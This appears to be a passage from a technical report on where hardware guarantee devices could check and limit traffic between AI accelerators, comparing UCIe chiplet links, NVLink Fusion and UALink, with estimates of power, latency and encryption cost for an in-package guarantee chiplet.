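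The physical layer consists of lanes that each carry one bit at a time in one direction, so a data rate of 64 GT/s (billion transfers per second) means 64 Gb/s per lane. UCIe-S is for standard packages, whose wires run through the organic substrate, and UCIe-A is for advanced packages, whose wires run through a silicon interposer or bridge. Version 3.0 added rates of 48 and 64 GT/s; the previous maximum was 32 GT/s. The table gives Rea and Choudhary's figures, some of which are targets.

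| | UCIe-S | UCIe-A |
|---|---|---|
| Data lanes per module, each way | 16 | 64 |
| Bump pitch | 100–130 µm | 25–55 µm |
| Reach | Under 25 mm | Under 2 mm |
| Bandwidth per mm of die edge at 48 GT/s | 278 GB/s | 1,975 GB/s |
| Bandwidth per mm of die edge at 64 GT/s | 370 GB/s | 2,634 GB/s |
| Energy per bit at 48 and 64 GT/s | 0.75 pJ | 0.5 pJ |

These bandwidths count both directions. *A UCIe Optical I/O Retimer Chiplet for AI Scale-up* (Stojanovic, 2025) describes an Ayar Labs chip that reaches 112 GB/s per millimetre at 16 GT/s, counting both directions, exactly half the consortium's figure for UCIe-S at 32 GT/s.

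The MI455X sends all 3.6 TB/s of its scale-up traffic off the package on 72 lanes in each direction, over a set of copper cables. At 64 GT/s, UCIe-A would carry the same traffic through 1.4 mm of die edge and use about 14 W. UCIe-S would need almost 10 mm of edge.

In-package links also have low latency. Rebellions, whose Rebel100 accelerator joins four chiplets over UCIe-A, reports a latency of 11 nanoseconds for a link running at 16 GT/s. A retimer on a copper cable adds about 60 nanoseconds.

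The second layer, the die-to-die adapter, handles errors. It attaches a short checksum to each block of data, and if the checksum does not match on arrival, the sender transmits the block again. Das Sharma's white paper *UCIe 3.0 Specification* gives an error rate of one bit in 10¹² at 64 GT/s and one in 10¹⁵ at 48 GT/s. A 64-lane module carries 4.1 × 10¹² bits a second in each direction at 64 GT/s, so the adapter would have to correct about four errors a second, compared with about one every five minutes at 48 GT/s.

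The protocol layer determines what the bits mean. UCIe can carry PCIe or CXL, a related standard for sharing memory between processors. It also has a streaming mode that can carry any protocol, including a company's own, so a device that follows UCIe could receive every bit on a streaming link correctly and still be unable to interpret the data. In raw mode, the data bypass the adapter, and the two dies have to handle errors themselves.

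The slow channel, called the sideband, has its own clock and data wires and runs at 800 MHz. The dies use it to set up the main link and to exchange management messages. Version 3.0 extended its reach from 25 to 100 mm, but only for UCIe-S. This lets one managing die, the director chiplet, connect directly to each of the others, so its messages don't have to pass through other chiplets. Das Sharma counts this as a benefit for security as well as speed. An urgent message can interrupt ordinary sideband traffic and cross a link within 60 nanoseconds.

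### Why nobody can insert a device after assembly

Bumps are the metal contacts that join a die to the wiring beneath it, and the bump pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring bumps. At a pitch of 45 µm, a square grid has almost 500 bumps per square millimetre. Once the maker has attached the die, the bumps lie between it and the interposer or bridge, where no probe can reach them.

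To insert a device, someone would have to lift the die without damaging it, attach another piece of silicon with a matching bump pattern, and align everything to within a few micrometres. The new wires also could not be longer than 2 mm.

UCIe-S has wider spacing and longer wires, but these also run through the package substrate without a connector. Direct stacking makes the link even harder for an outsider to access. The version of the standard for stacked dies works best with bumps less than 10 µm apart, and the link is vertical, so there is no wire between the dies to cut. The contacts are also easier to damage. The consortium initially aims for them to survive a static discharge of 5 volts, compared with 30 volts for UCIe-S and UCIe-A.

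A verifier could still examine a die before assembly. The UCIe Consortium's *UCIe 2.0 Specification* (2024) covers testing while the maker is sorting individual dies and can still probe their bumps. Such testing could help show that a die matches an approved design, but the verifier would also need evidence that the same die went into the package.

### The Alchip and Ayar Labs package

In September 2025, Alchip and Ayar Labs (2025) presented a design that combines chiplets with optics in an accelerator package. Alchip is a Taiwanese company that designs chips for other firms. According to Converge Digest, the design has two accelerator dies at the reticle size limit, four protocol converter chiplets, eight HBM stacks and eight optical engines.

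Tom's Hardware's *Industry's first TSMC COUPE-based optical connectivity solution for next-gen AI chips displayed* gives enough detail to follow a packet out of this package:

1. A compute die sends the data over UCIe-A to a protocol converter, crossing the first boundary.
2. The converter puts the data into the format of a scale-up protocol, such as UALink or Ethernet. It can also wrap up a company's own protocol and pass it on.
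3. The packet crosses the second boundary, over UCIe-S in streaming mode, to the electronic die of an optical engine.
4. The electronic die drives the modulators on the photonic die. The signal crosses the third boundary between these two dies.
5. The photonic die imprints the signal on laser light, which crosses the fourth boundary into a fibre through a detachable connector.

An outsider can reach only the fourth boundary, and by that point the packet has been converted to light. On a conventional board, the accelerator, network card and transceiver would be separate parts, with connectors between some of them.

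The converters are probably there because the two kinds of UCIe serve different distances. UCIe-A fits a lot of bandwidth along the edge of the accelerator die but reaches less than 2 mm, while UCIe-S can cross the substrate to engines farther away. *Revolutionizing AI Infrastructure* (Nenni, 2025) assigns UCIe-A to the electronic die of the optical engine, whereas Converge Digest agrees with Tom's Hardware that the converters bridge the two versions. The first account of the packet's route seems more likely, but outsiders would have no electrical access point under either.

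All scale-up traffic in this design goes through four converters, each carrying about 25 Tb/s if the load is even. Traffic between the two accelerator dies, or between those dies and their memory, does not pass through them. The converters are therefore natural places to check what leaves the package, though only the companies that design and assemble the package could add such a check.

The version that Alchip and Ayar Labs displayed was a mockup. They promised more than 100 Tb/s per accelerator, or 12.5 Tb/s for each of the eight engines. The Ayar Labs chip that Stojanovic tested carries 8 Tb/s, counting both directions (Gazettabyte, 2025). The test showed that UCIe traffic can leave a package over fibre. Data travelled from a die in one package to a die in another in under 25 nanoseconds, and the link ran for more than ten hours without an error.

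Ayar Labs has since moved closer to a product. In October 2026, Wiwynn (2026) announced a live demonstration of an optical compute system with Ayar Labs and the chip-design company GUC. On 4 December, Ayar Labs and MediaTek announced that they had sent the designs of several optical engines to TSMC for manufacture. Customers have yet to evaluate the first chips. Some of the engines are for near-packaged optics, so some buyers may not put them inside the accelerator package.

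### How standard the internal boundaries are

On a single large die, the circuits that drive external links are a few millimetres from the arithmetic circuits, and only the die's designer can change what lies between them. In a chiplet package, a second company can in principle supply one of the dies, and a standard link would let it do so without learning how the others work. UCIe keeps this advantage of a board-level connector, but it doesn't allow a part to be plugged in later.

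The largest accelerator makers have so far given outside companies little chance to use UCIe. Nvidia connects Rubin's compute dies with its own link, NV-HBI. AMD connects the MI455X's dies with its own Infinity Fabric, as it did in the previous generation. Both companies belong to the UCIe Consortium, but a company that designs both ends of a link gains little from following a common standard.

Tom's Hardware says that companies have been slow to adopt UCIe and that the Rebel 100 is one of the first products to join several chiplets with UCIe-A. Even that product uses the link to make one company's four chiplets behave like a single die. UCIe is more likely to be adopted where a company buys some of its chiplets, as Alchip and Ayar Labs expect smaller accelerator designers to do. An NVLink chiplet could occupy the same place in the package.

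A guarantee device designed for UCIe would therefore not fit today's Nvidia or AMD packages. It might fit custom accelerators that use purchased optical or networking chiplets, but the streaming links in those accelerators may carry proprietary protocols. If they do, the device's designer would need the accelerator maker's documentation to read the traffic, much as a third party would need Nvidia's documentation to read NVLink traffic on a copper cable.

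### What UCIe specifies for management and security

UCIe 2.0 introduced a common management system for packages with chiplets from several suppliers. It discovers which chiplets are present, configures them, reports errors and retrieves logs. For testing and debugging, each chiplet has a hub that routes requests to its internal test and monitoring functions.

The standard allows management traffic to leave the package through a bridge to an external connection, such as PCIe or SMBus, a slow bus for management. A verifier might use this bridge to list the chiplets or read their logs, but it would depend on what each chiplet reported and what the maker let it see. The Ayar Labs chip can also send sideband messages over its optical links, so a verifier would have to include management traffic when checking what leaves by fibre.

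UCIe's security provisions are much more limited. The consortium's presentation of UCIe 2.0 mentions a root of trust, the component on which a system's other security checks depend, but states that the standard defines only access control. Access control determines who may use a chiplet's management and debugging functions, but it does not prove that the chiplet is genuine or hide the data on its main link. Neither Das Sharma's nor Rea and Choudhary's list of new features in version 3.0 includes authentication between chiplets or encryption of the traffic between them.

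A package designer can add these protections. AMD's MI455X, for example, supports SPDM, an industry protocol that lets one component check another's identity and firmware. AMD presents SPDM as a way to secure the supply chain and keep untrusted firmware off the GPU, but does not say that the dies use it to check one another. A verifier relying on such a check would need to know which die responded and whether the response covered the others.

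Control of firmware is a related problem. In UCIe 3.0, the director chiplet can load firmware from outside the package and distribute it to the other chiplets to start up with. Each chiplet then doesn't need its own storage, but a compromised director could give the others altered code unless they checked it themselves. The package designer chooses which company supplies the director and whose signature, if any, the firmware must carry.

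## Who controls the interface under NVLink Fusion and UALink

A protocol is the set of rules that both ends of a link follow to format data, correct errors and interpret commands. It does not determine where the link physically ends. Nvidia's NVLink-C2C, for example, can run across a circuit board, a silicon interposer or a wafer, according to Converge Digest. By September 2026, Marvell, which designs networking chips, had put co-packaged optics into switches for both Ethernet and UALink, as 张 reports in *AI基础设施撞上“墙”！Marvell：铜连接、内存瓶颈成下一阶段算力扩张关键*.

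The link's protocol determines who can build a device for it. An inline guarantee processor has to exchange valid traffic with the chips on both sides, so its designer needs documentation, legal permission and often keys. Nvidia controls the documentation and permission for NVLink. UALink has a public specification, written by a group that includes several of Nvidia's competitors and largest customers.

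### What Nvidia licenses

Before Nvidia announced NVLink Fusion in May 2025, companies could not connect accelerators they had designed themselves to an NVLink network. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Licenses NVLink Memory Ports To CPU And Accelerator Makers* describes Fusion as a licence for NVLink's port designs and the memory-sharing protocol that runs over them. Nvidia also offers its switches, copper cabling, cooling and rack design, so a licensee can design a processor and get most of the rest of the machine from Nvidia and its suppliers.

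CPU makers and accelerator makers connect in different ways. A CPU maker licenses the NVLink-C2C circuits as a design block and builds them into its own die. For an accelerator, Nvidia supplies a finished chiplet with UCIe on one side and NVLink on the other. NVIDIA's *Building Custom AI Infrastructure with NVLink Fusion* (2025) gives enough detail to follow a write from one custom accelerator to another:

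1. The licensee's die sends a write request over UCIe. The format resembles CHI, a protocol from the chip designer Arm for moving data between parts of a processor.
2. Nvidia's chiplet translates the request into NVLink and sends it through the copper cables at the back of the rack.
3. An NVLink switch forwards the request to the chiplet in the second accelerator's package.
4. That chiplet translates the request back, and the second die writes the data to its memory.

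Everything specific to NVLink stays inside the chiplet. This saves the licensee a lot of design work, but the licensee may then know little more than an outsider about the traffic on the cable.

| Part of an NVLink Fusion rack | Possible supplier |
|---|---|
| Accelerator die | Nvidia or the licensee |
| CPU | Nvidia or the licensee |
| NVLink chiplet for a custom accelerator | Nvidia |
| NVLink switch | Nvidia |
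| Backplane cables and rack | Nvidia's partners, to Nvidia's design |
| Network cards | Any company |
| Scale-out switches | Any company |

The network cards are the most promising place for an external guarantee processor. Nvidia does not let customers replace the scale-out cards in a Vera Rubin tray, but NVLink Fusion licensees can choose their own. Amazon plans to use its own network adapters and its Nitro system with Trainium4, which will be its first accelerator to use NVLink Fusion. An interlock on those cards would need Amazon's agreement but not Nvidia's, though NVLink traffic would still bypass it.

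Nvidia is extending its licences to memory. *NVIDIA Unveils NVHBM Memory To Turbocharge AI Chip Speeds By 30%* (Killian, 2026) describes a version of HBM that partners can license. A custom accelerator could then have Nvidia technology on both its memory links and its scale-up links.

### Guarantee logic next to the NVLink chiplet

All of a custom accelerator's NVLink traffic must cross the UCIe link to Nvidia's chiplet. A licensee could put guarantee logic at the edge of its own die, just before that link, and leave the chiplet unchanged. The logic could read each request and hold it back if necessary. It would also receive the data before the chiplet could encrypt them.

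The difficulty depends on how the licensee connects the chiplet to the rest of its die. Nvidia allows the licensee to give NVLink access only to DMA engines, which are circuits that copy blocks of data between memories, or to let the processing elements that do the arithmetic read and write remote memory directly. With DMA engines, a single command sets a transfer's source, destination and length, so the logic can examine the transfer as a whole. With direct access, the logic receives a stream of small requests from all over the die and has to work out which ones belong together.

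The logic would probably also need Nvidia's address map. A request contains a memory address, and Nvidia's management software assigns each range of addresses to an accelerator. Without the map, the logic could count the data that leave but might not be able to determine where they go.

A verifier who relied on this arrangement would have to trust the licensee, which would design both the accelerator and the checking logic. The original flexHEG proposal put the guarantee processor outside the accelerator partly to avoid needing that trust. The checking logic would also miss traffic on the accelerator's other links, including the one to its CPU.

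Because the boundary follows UCIe, an independent company could in principle make a chiplet to go between the licensee's die and Nvidia's. That company would need documentation for Nvidia's variant of CHI, and Nvidia and the licensee would both have to accept a third die in the path.

### What the terms allow

When NVLink Fusion launched, Nvidia let customers combine its GPUs with a custom CPU, or its CPUs with a custom accelerator, but not use both kinds of custom chip in one system. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces NVLink Fusion Bringing NVLink to Third Party CPUs and Accelerators* considered this a licensing restriction with no apparent technical reason. XPU.pub's *Nvidia GB300 board connects CPU and GPUs with NVLink* inferred that licensees had to put an Nvidia chip at one end of each link.

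Nvidia has since relaxed the rule, and by August 2025 it was offering configurations that combine a custom CPU with a custom accelerator. But in a rack of custom accelerators, each scale-up link still runs from an Nvidia chiplet to an Nvidia switch, so Nvidia designs the silicon at both ends.

Nvidia has publicly described what licensees receive under the programme, but not whether they may inspect or block traffic on their own side of the UCIe link. It would have little reason to object to logic that only monitored traffic, since the chiplet would behave exactly as before. But logic that delayed or dropped requests could cause errors elsewhere in the rack, and Nvidia, which supplies the chiplet's firmware and the switch-management software, might refuse to support it. A licensee would want to settle this in the contract before designing the die.

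### NVLink Fusion's adopters

The list of adopters has grown quickly, although their announcements mostly concern future products.

| Company | Product | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu | MONAKA-X CPU, for the Japanese supercomputer FugakuNEXT | 2025 |
| Amazon | Trainium4 accelerator | December 2025 |
| d-Matrix | Raptor accelerator | September 2026 |
| MediaTek | Custom accelerators | September 2026 |
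| Rebellions | R200 accelerator | November 2026 |

MediaTek's decision came with a $3.5 billion investment from Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia pours $3.5 billion into MediaTek*. Rebellions already uses UCIe to connect the chiplets in its current accelerator, so Nvidia's interface should be familiar to the company. Nvidia says SK Telecom plans to install the R200 systems in its data centre, with support from South Korea's science ministry.

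Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces NVLink Fusion to allow custom CPUs and AI Accelerators* named Qualcomm and Fujitsu among the first companies that would use NVLink Fusion with their CPUs, but Qualcomm is not on the partner list that NVIDIA published in September 2026. That list includes two optics companies, Ayar Labs and Lightmatter, which suggests that some custom accelerators may eventually run NVLink over fibre.

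Much of the appeal for d-Matrix is that it doesn't have to develop a rack. Nvidia also promises a third of the latency of off-the-shelf Ethernet. Nvidia's d-Matrix announcement gives a bandwidth of 3 TB/s per accelerator, in line with the reduced figure for a Rubin GPU, but its NVLink Fusion product page still gives the original 3.6 TB/s. Each company that accepts Nvidia's offer adds another accelerator with an interface that only Nvidia can open.

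### How UALink works

Twelve companies lead the UALink Consortium, which dates from October 2024. They include AMD, Intel, Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese company Alibaba. The consortium published version 1.0 of its standard in April 2025. Kalyanasundharam (2025), in *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification*, describes a stack of four layers:

- The protocol layer handles requests to read, write or update another accelerator's memory, and the replies.
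- The transaction layer packs requests, replies and data into 64-byte units.
- The data link layer groups these units into 640-byte blocks, adds a checksum and sends a block again if it arrives damaged.
- The physical layer adds an error-correcting code, which brings each block to 680 bytes, and transmits it with slightly modified Ethernet circuits.

Each lane signals at 212.5 Gb/s to deliver 200 Gb/s because of the extra 40 bytes. Four lanes make a station, which carries 800 Gb/s in each direction. An accelerator with the scale-up bandwidth of AMD's MI455X would need 18 stations.

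Each accelerator in a group has its own 10-bit identifier, so version 1.0 supports at most 1,024 accelerators. An accelerator spreads its traffic evenly over several ports, each of which leads to a different switch. The design assumes one to four racks, cables shorter than 4 metres, and a round trip of less than a microsecond.

Version 2.0 followed in April 2026. It puts the two lower layers in a separate specification. According to the UALink Consortium's *Specifications*, this lets the consortium introduce new speeds and physical layers without rewriting the other documents. A move from copper to fibre would therefore not have to change the meaning of the traffic. Version 2.0 also adds a management specification and a chiplet specification compatible with UCIe 3.0.

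With the chiplet specification, a UALink accelerator could be structured like an NVLink Fusion one, with a networking chiplet next to the compute die. But several companies could make the UALink chiplet, and one of them could include guarantee functions that an outside auditor had checked.

### Permission to build a UALink device

Anyone can download UALink Consortium's *UALink 1.0 Specification* (2025), but the evaluation agreement lets a company use it only for internal evaluation. A non-member that builds a product does so at its own risk and must obtain any patent rights it needs from their owners.

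Membership solves most of this at little cost. According to the UALink Consortium's *Join Us*, an adopter pays $3,000 a year plus $2,000 on joining, and may then implement the standard with the protections in the consortium's participation agreement. A contributor pays $15,000 a year plus $10,000 on joining, and can also take part in the technical working groups. A verification body that joined as a contributor could propose a standard way for an inspection device to identify itself and obtain keys.

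Permission is less certain for an open-source guarantee processor, which Petrie and Aarne would prefer. The member that designed it would have permission, but a rival state that manufactured its own copy from the published design might also need to join. Alibaba's seat suggests that both US and Chinese companies can belong, though export controls or sanctions could still exclude a particular manufacturer.

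UALink circuit designs are also for sale. SemiWiki describes a set from the chip-software company Synopsys that includes a UALink controller, the physical layer and an encryption module fast enough for 200 Gb/s lanes. A small team could license these designs and concentrate on the guarantee functions. There is no comparable way to buy an NVLink port for an independent inspection device.

### An inline device on UALink

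An inline device would be easier to build for a UALink cable than for NVLink 6, because UALink uses ordinary Ethernet signalling, with separate wires for each direction. UALink also works with existing Ethernet cables, connectors and retimers.

To read the traffic, the device must first correct errors, which requires collecting at least one complete 680-byte block. Collecting a block takes 6.4 nanoseconds on a four-lane link, which is little compared with the 60 nanoseconds that a retimer adds. Error correction, the guarantee processor's checks and any decryption would add more delay. A device that waited for several blocks before releasing the first could use up much of the one-microsecond round trip.

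Petrie and Aarne's method of counting operations would need some adaptation for both UALink and NVLink, because neither link has long messages to put the log in front of. Accelerators write directly into each other's memory, and a single UALink write carries at most 256 bytes. The interlock could place the log in a reserved part of the receiver's memory before a transfer begins, if the accelerator's software signaled that the transfer was about to start.

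Recording only which accelerator wrote to which would be easier. In an example from Kalyanasundharam, the data from five full writes fills 20 64-byte units, and all the headers and replies, plus one flow-control message, fit into one more. A device that left out the data would store about 5% of the traffic.

Encryption is the main obstacle for an external guarantee processor. UALink's optional security feature, UALinkSec, can encrypt requests and replies from one accelerator to the other, so that neither a switch nor a device on the cable can read them. Kalyanasundharam's list of threats it should stop includes a physical adversary who has placed "an interposer" on the link to read or alter traffic, which is also how an external guarantee processor would work.

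On systems with confidential computing, the customer's protected software environment configures UALinkSec, so the device would need the customer's cooperation to get the keys. The standard makes encryption and authentication separate choices. Encryption alone would prevent the device from reading messages but not from corrupting them. If authentication were also enabled, the receiver would detect any change, including a replay of an old message. Either way, the device could still stop traffic, and it could probably tell which accelerators were communicating, because the switches need a readable destination to route each request.

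If the device did have the keys, it would have to decrypt and re-encrypt everything. By Petrie and Aarne's rule of thumb, doing this for all of an MI455X's scale-up traffic would take about 27% of an H100's capacity. Dedicated encryption circuits like those from Synopsys should be far more efficient, but the device would need enough of them for 18 stations.

The accelerator maker would keep some control even over an open link. UALink's data link layer lets each end request the other's device and port identifiers, so the maker's firmware could reject an unrecognised device. The same layer has a small channel for messages between the firmware at the two ends, and a device that checked only memory requests would miss those messages.

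### Building the guarantee functions into a UALink switch

A member of the consortium could also make a UALink switch with guarantee functions. In the standard arrangement, scale-up traffic already passes through switches, so this would not add a stage to the link. But each accelerator spreads its traffic over several switches, so the operator would have to connect every port to a switch of this type, because traffic through even one ordinary switch would bypass the guarantee functions.

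Version 1.0 of UALink already provides for a simple kind of blocking. A switch can divide a group of accelerators into virtual pods, whose members can exchange data only with one another. Normally the operator's management software sets these divisions. If an approved processor controlled them instead, it could limit how many accelerators worked together, and it would not need to decrypt anything.

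The UALink 2.0 standard may let switches read the data they carry. Converge Digest's *UALink 2.0 Adds In-Network Compute, Chiplet Support and 200G Performance* reports that the standard introduces computation inside the network. For example, a switch adds up numbers from many accelerators and returns the total. An ordinary switch cannot add encrypted numbers, so the operator would have to leave this traffic unencrypted or give the switch the keys. Nvidia's NVLink switches do similar calculations. A UALink member could combine such calculations with an inspection function, but on NVLink only Nvidia could.

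### UALink's weak adoption

The UALink Consortium had over 70 contributors and adopters in April 2025 and more than 100 members that August, according to its *UALink 200G 1.0 Specification Overview* (2025). Membership fees are low enough that joining is weak evidence that a company will build anything. Four of the twelve leading members, Amazon, Intel, Astera Labs and Synopsys, are also on Nvidia's list of NVLink Fusion partners. AMD and Astera Labs welcomed version 2.0 in the consortium's *Statement of Support for the UALink 2.0 Specification* (2026), but AMD's product does not yet use the full standard.

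That product is the Helios rack with MI455X accelerators. According to *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* (Shilov, 2026), the accelerators in the first racks exchange UALink commands over Ethernet links and switches.

The prospects for native UALink worsened on 4 December 2026. Shilov (2026), in *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches*, reports that Marvell has stopped developing native UALink switches and will focus on UALink-over-Ethernet and other Ethernet products for scale-up. Marvell's chief executive explained the decision by quoting an industry saying, "Ethernet always wins". In September, a Marvell executive had described UALink as inherently more efficient than sending Ethernet packets. Other companies may still make native switches, but a guarantee device designed for such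 switches could now be used in fewer machines.

Some scale-up designs do not use UALink. INTERNET Watch's *Scale-up Network（4）「UALink」と「SUE」、Scale-upで持ちきりだった2025 OCP Global Summitの注目講演* (2026) discusses UALink alongside Broadcom's Scale-Up Ethernet (SUE). Ethernet's success would not necessarily hurt a verifier. Many companies know how to build Ethernet equipment, and a modified switch could block traffic between two accelerators using only their addresses. To interpret the traffic, however, the switch's designer would need to know how each accelerator maker packs memory commands into Ethernet frames.

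### The three options compared

| | NVLink Fusion | Native UALink | UALink over Ethernet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Copper backplane, with difficulty; UCIe link only inside the package | Cables and switch ports | Cables and switch ports |
| Paths around it | CPU link and network cards | CPU link, network cards and any unapproved switch | CPU link, network cards and any unapproved switch |
| Reading | Nvidia's protocol on the cable; the licensee can read requests on its own die | Public specification, but keys needed if encrypted | Also needs the packing format; keys needed if encrypted |
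| Blocking | Nvidia's switch or the licensee's die | Inline device or switch | Inline device or switch |
| Permission to build | Nvidia, for anything on NVLink; the licensee, for its own die | Consortium membership | No single company for Ethernet; consortium membership for UALink functions |
| Accelerators | Nvidia's GPUs now use NVLink; custom accelerators planned | Not AMD's first Helios racks | MI455X in the first Helios racks |

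UALink is the better interface for an independent device, but a verifier has to monitor the accelerators that operators buy, and most of those use NVLink. NVLink Fusion is likely to add more. An agreement that relied on UALink devices would leave NVLink accelerators unmonitored unless it also restricted the use of accelerators with closed interfaces, and that would exclude most of the machines now training frontier models.

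An open interface also does not make operators install the device or hand over keys. To require that, a government would need a condition in a purchase contract, an export licence or a treaty. The same condition could require Nvidia to document NVLink for an approved inspector or to add inspection functions to its own switch. The rule would then reach every NVLink rack if Nvidia alone complied.

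## A separate guarantee chip inside the accelerator package

The company that designs an accelerator package could put a guarantee chiplet on a link between two dies, so that all traffic on the link would have to pass through it. The chiplet would be a small, separate chip that outsiders could audit, like the external processor in the original flexHEG proposal.

Placing the chip inside the package would also protect it from the operator, who might detach an external device. A chiplet sits on thousands of tiny contacts in a sealed package, and removing it would cut the link. Petrie and Aarne suggest placing a guarantee processor close to fragile parts or to the link's wiring, which would make it harder to tamper with.

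### How a write request passes through the chip

AMD's MI455X has a suitable place for a guarantee chiplet, between a fabric die and the I/O die that drives the scale-up links. In a package with co-packaged optics, an optical engine could replace the I/O die.

Suppose one accelerator writes data to another's memory. A chiplet version of Petrie and Aarne's interlock could handle the request as follows:

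1. The fabric die sends the chiplet the destination address and the data, which it has not encrypted.
2. The chiplet uses the maker's address map to find out which accelerator the address belongs to, and checks that accelerator against a list of machines approved for the job.
3. It records the length of the transfer, stores a hash of a sample of the data, and sends its log of operation counts along with the data.
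4. It encrypts the data and adds a code that lets the receiver detect any change. The address stays readable because the switches need it.
5. The I/O die puts the request into the format of the scale-up protocol and transmits it.
6. The chiplet in the receiving package decrypts the data, checks the code, merges the two logs and passes the data on.

If a request breaks a rule, the chiplet should return an error. If it silently discarded the request, the accelerator might wait indefinitely for a reply.

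Petrie and Aarne describe a key exchange that limits communication to approved machines. The operator first declares which accelerators will communicate. Each guarantee processor then obtains the public keys of its permitted partners, either from an outside authority that approves each cluster or from a local table. It generates a random session key and sends each partner an encrypted copy. An accelerator outside the list never receives a key, so it cannot read the traffic. Each sender uses one key for all its partners, which suits the one-to-many transfers common in AI. But an attacker who broke into one guarantee chip could read or forge traffic from every machine that had sent it a key.

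Switches that do calculations on the traffic would need keys too, so Petrie and Aarne would turn them into flexHEG devices. For NVLink, Nvidia would have to change its switch as well as its accelerator package.

The chiplet can't count the accelerator's operations from link traffic alone. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the accelerator's performance counters, the programs sent to it, or its power draw. The counters are on the compute die, which the verifier may not trust, so the chiplet should also redo samples of the work. A Blackwell B200 GPU has 192 streaming multiprocessors and can draw 1,200 W, so an equally efficient guarantee chip would need about 6 W to redo work at the speed of one multiprocessor.

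### Changing the chip's rules

New rules would probably reach the guarantee chiplet through the director chiplet, over the package's management link. The package's designer chooses the director, so the guarantee chiplet would have to verify the rules' signatures itself.

Petrie and Aarne would require different numbers of signatures for different changes. Replacing the whole system might take signatures from a supermajority of the named parties, while changing a parameter within an agreed range might take fewer signatures. An update could also change who approves later updates.

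An operator could decline to install an unwelcome update. That is acceptable for verification, because the chip's signed statement identifies the rules it used. For enforced rules, the chip would require periodic licences, each specifying the oldest version of the rules still allowed. With three-month licences, an operator could delay a new rule for up to three months. A data centre with no internet connection could receive licences through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction.

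The parties might also want a minimum level of service that no later vote could take away. Petrie and Aarne consider a permanent fallback ruleset that slows the accelerator but never disables it. If that ruleset had a security flaw, nobody could repair it without the users' cooperation.

Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor to include reprogrammable logic or a general-purpose processor, which would allow many repairs in software. But if a flaw were in the chip's fixed circuits, the owner would have to replace the whole package, including the GPU and its memory.

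### The power and space for an extra hop

The MI455X has 14.4 Tb/s of scale-up bandwidth in each direction, the same as Nvidia first announced for Rubin. A 64-lane UCIe module at 64 GT/s carries 4.1 Tb/s each way, so a link of this size needs four modules at each end. A pass-through chiplet needs four on each of two faces, or eight in total.

Every bit then crosses two die-to-die links instead of one. The added link carries 28.8 Tb/s, counting both directions. At Rea and Choudhary's target of 0.5 pJ per bit for UCIe-A, it would draw 14.4 W at full load.

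Results from several published links can replace the target. *A 0.29 pJ/b 5.27 Tb/s/mm UCIe Advanced Package Link* describes two links in a 3 nm process, one for an advanced package and one for a standard package. In *ISSCC 2026*, a review of a chip-design conference, Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026) report a TSMC link that runs through a small silicon bridge containing transistors. The edge lengths in the table are for one face of the chiplet.

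| Link | Energy per bit | Power of the added hop | Die edge per face |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCIe-A target, 64 GT/s | 0.5 pJ | 14.4 W | 1.4 mm |
| TSMC's active bridge, 32 Gb/s per lane | 0.36 pJ | 10.4 W | 2.7 mm |
| 3 nm UCIe-A link | 0.29 pJ | 8.4 W | 2.7 mm |
| 3 nm UCIe-S link | 0.52 pJ | 15.0 W | 32 mm |

Synopsys' *The Road to 64G UCIe IP* gives a module width of 388 micrometres, so the first row rounds up to about 1.6 mm in whole modules. In February, the chip-design company GUC (2026) sent TSMC a 64 Gb/s design with the same edge density for manufacture. The last row is impractical because few dies have a side that long.

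Published energy figures often leave out the digital circuits around a link. Ahmad and colleagues report that Microsoft measured 0.226 pJ per bit for the analogue part of its own link and 0.33 pJ per bit with the digital part included, which is 46% more. A similar increase would raise the 14.4 W to about 21 W.

Even 21 W is under 2% of what a B200 can draw and far below the roughly 600 W needed to relay the same traffic outside the package with pluggable transceivers. All the added link power would heat the guarantee chiplet, because it holds the extra receiver and transmitter for each bit.

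The delay is small too. IEEE (2023) lists a latency of under 2 nanoseconds for UCIe, compared with more than 20 for network links, which take over 100 more if they use error correction. A request and its reply pass through a guarantee chiplet four times. At 2 nanoseconds per pass, or the 11 that Rebellions measured, the extra hops would add 8 to 44 nanoseconds to a round trip of about a microsecond, and the checks themselves would add more.

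### Handling data at full speed

Reading the traffic may be harder than carrying it. According to Synopsys, the logic behind one module at 64 Gb/s per lane must handle 256 bytes every half a nanosecond in each direction, over 4,096 signal wires within the module's narrow width. Eight modules would have almost 33,000 such wires. Synopsys warns that wiring congestion can become unmanageable when a die has several modules, and it has little reason to exaggerate the difficulty because it sells these designs.

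Encryption is the other large use of power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting 900 GB/s would take about 3% of an H100's capacity. Scaled up to the 3.6 TB/s in this example, that becomes about 14%, or about 95 W of the H100's rated 700 W. This is several times the power used by the hop, so a guarantee chiplet would need dedicated encryption circuits. It would still do less work than a device on the cable, which would have to decrypt and re-encrypt everything, because outgoing data inside the package are unencrypted and the chiplet only has to encrypt them.

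AES-GCM, the usual method for encrypting and authenticating data, also need not add much delay. The chip can generate a random-looking stream of bits before the data arrive, then combine it with them almost instantly. The authentication code can follow separately. If authenticating everything takes too much power, Petrie and Aarne propose checking an unpredictable sample.

The chiplet could hold back only a little data at a time, because storing one microsecond of traffic in one direction takes 1.8 MB and storing one second would take 1.8 TB. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an interlock might delay unexplained outside data by a few seconds, to stop an operator from secretly splitting a large training run between clusters. That could work on a slow external connection, but a chiplet on a scale-up link would instead have to signal the sender to stop.

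### Reading a copy from a buffer

Petrie and Aarne describe an easier design in which another part of the accelerator handles the fast traffic and the guarantee processor reads from a buffer on its path. In a chiplet package, that buffer could be on the I/O die. The guarantee chip would then add no delay to the traffic, and a fault in the chip would not necessarily break the link.

Copying everything, however, would not reduce the link hardware needed. The copied data from both directions flows one way, into the guarantee chip, and a UCIe module has only 64 lanes in that direction. Copying 28.8 Tb/s would require the capacity of just over seven modules, so the chip would again need eight.

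The savings come from reading only part of the traffic. One module could carry about 14% of the traffic for around 2 W. If headers made up about 5% of the traffic, as in the UALink example, the module could carry all of them plus a random sample of the data.

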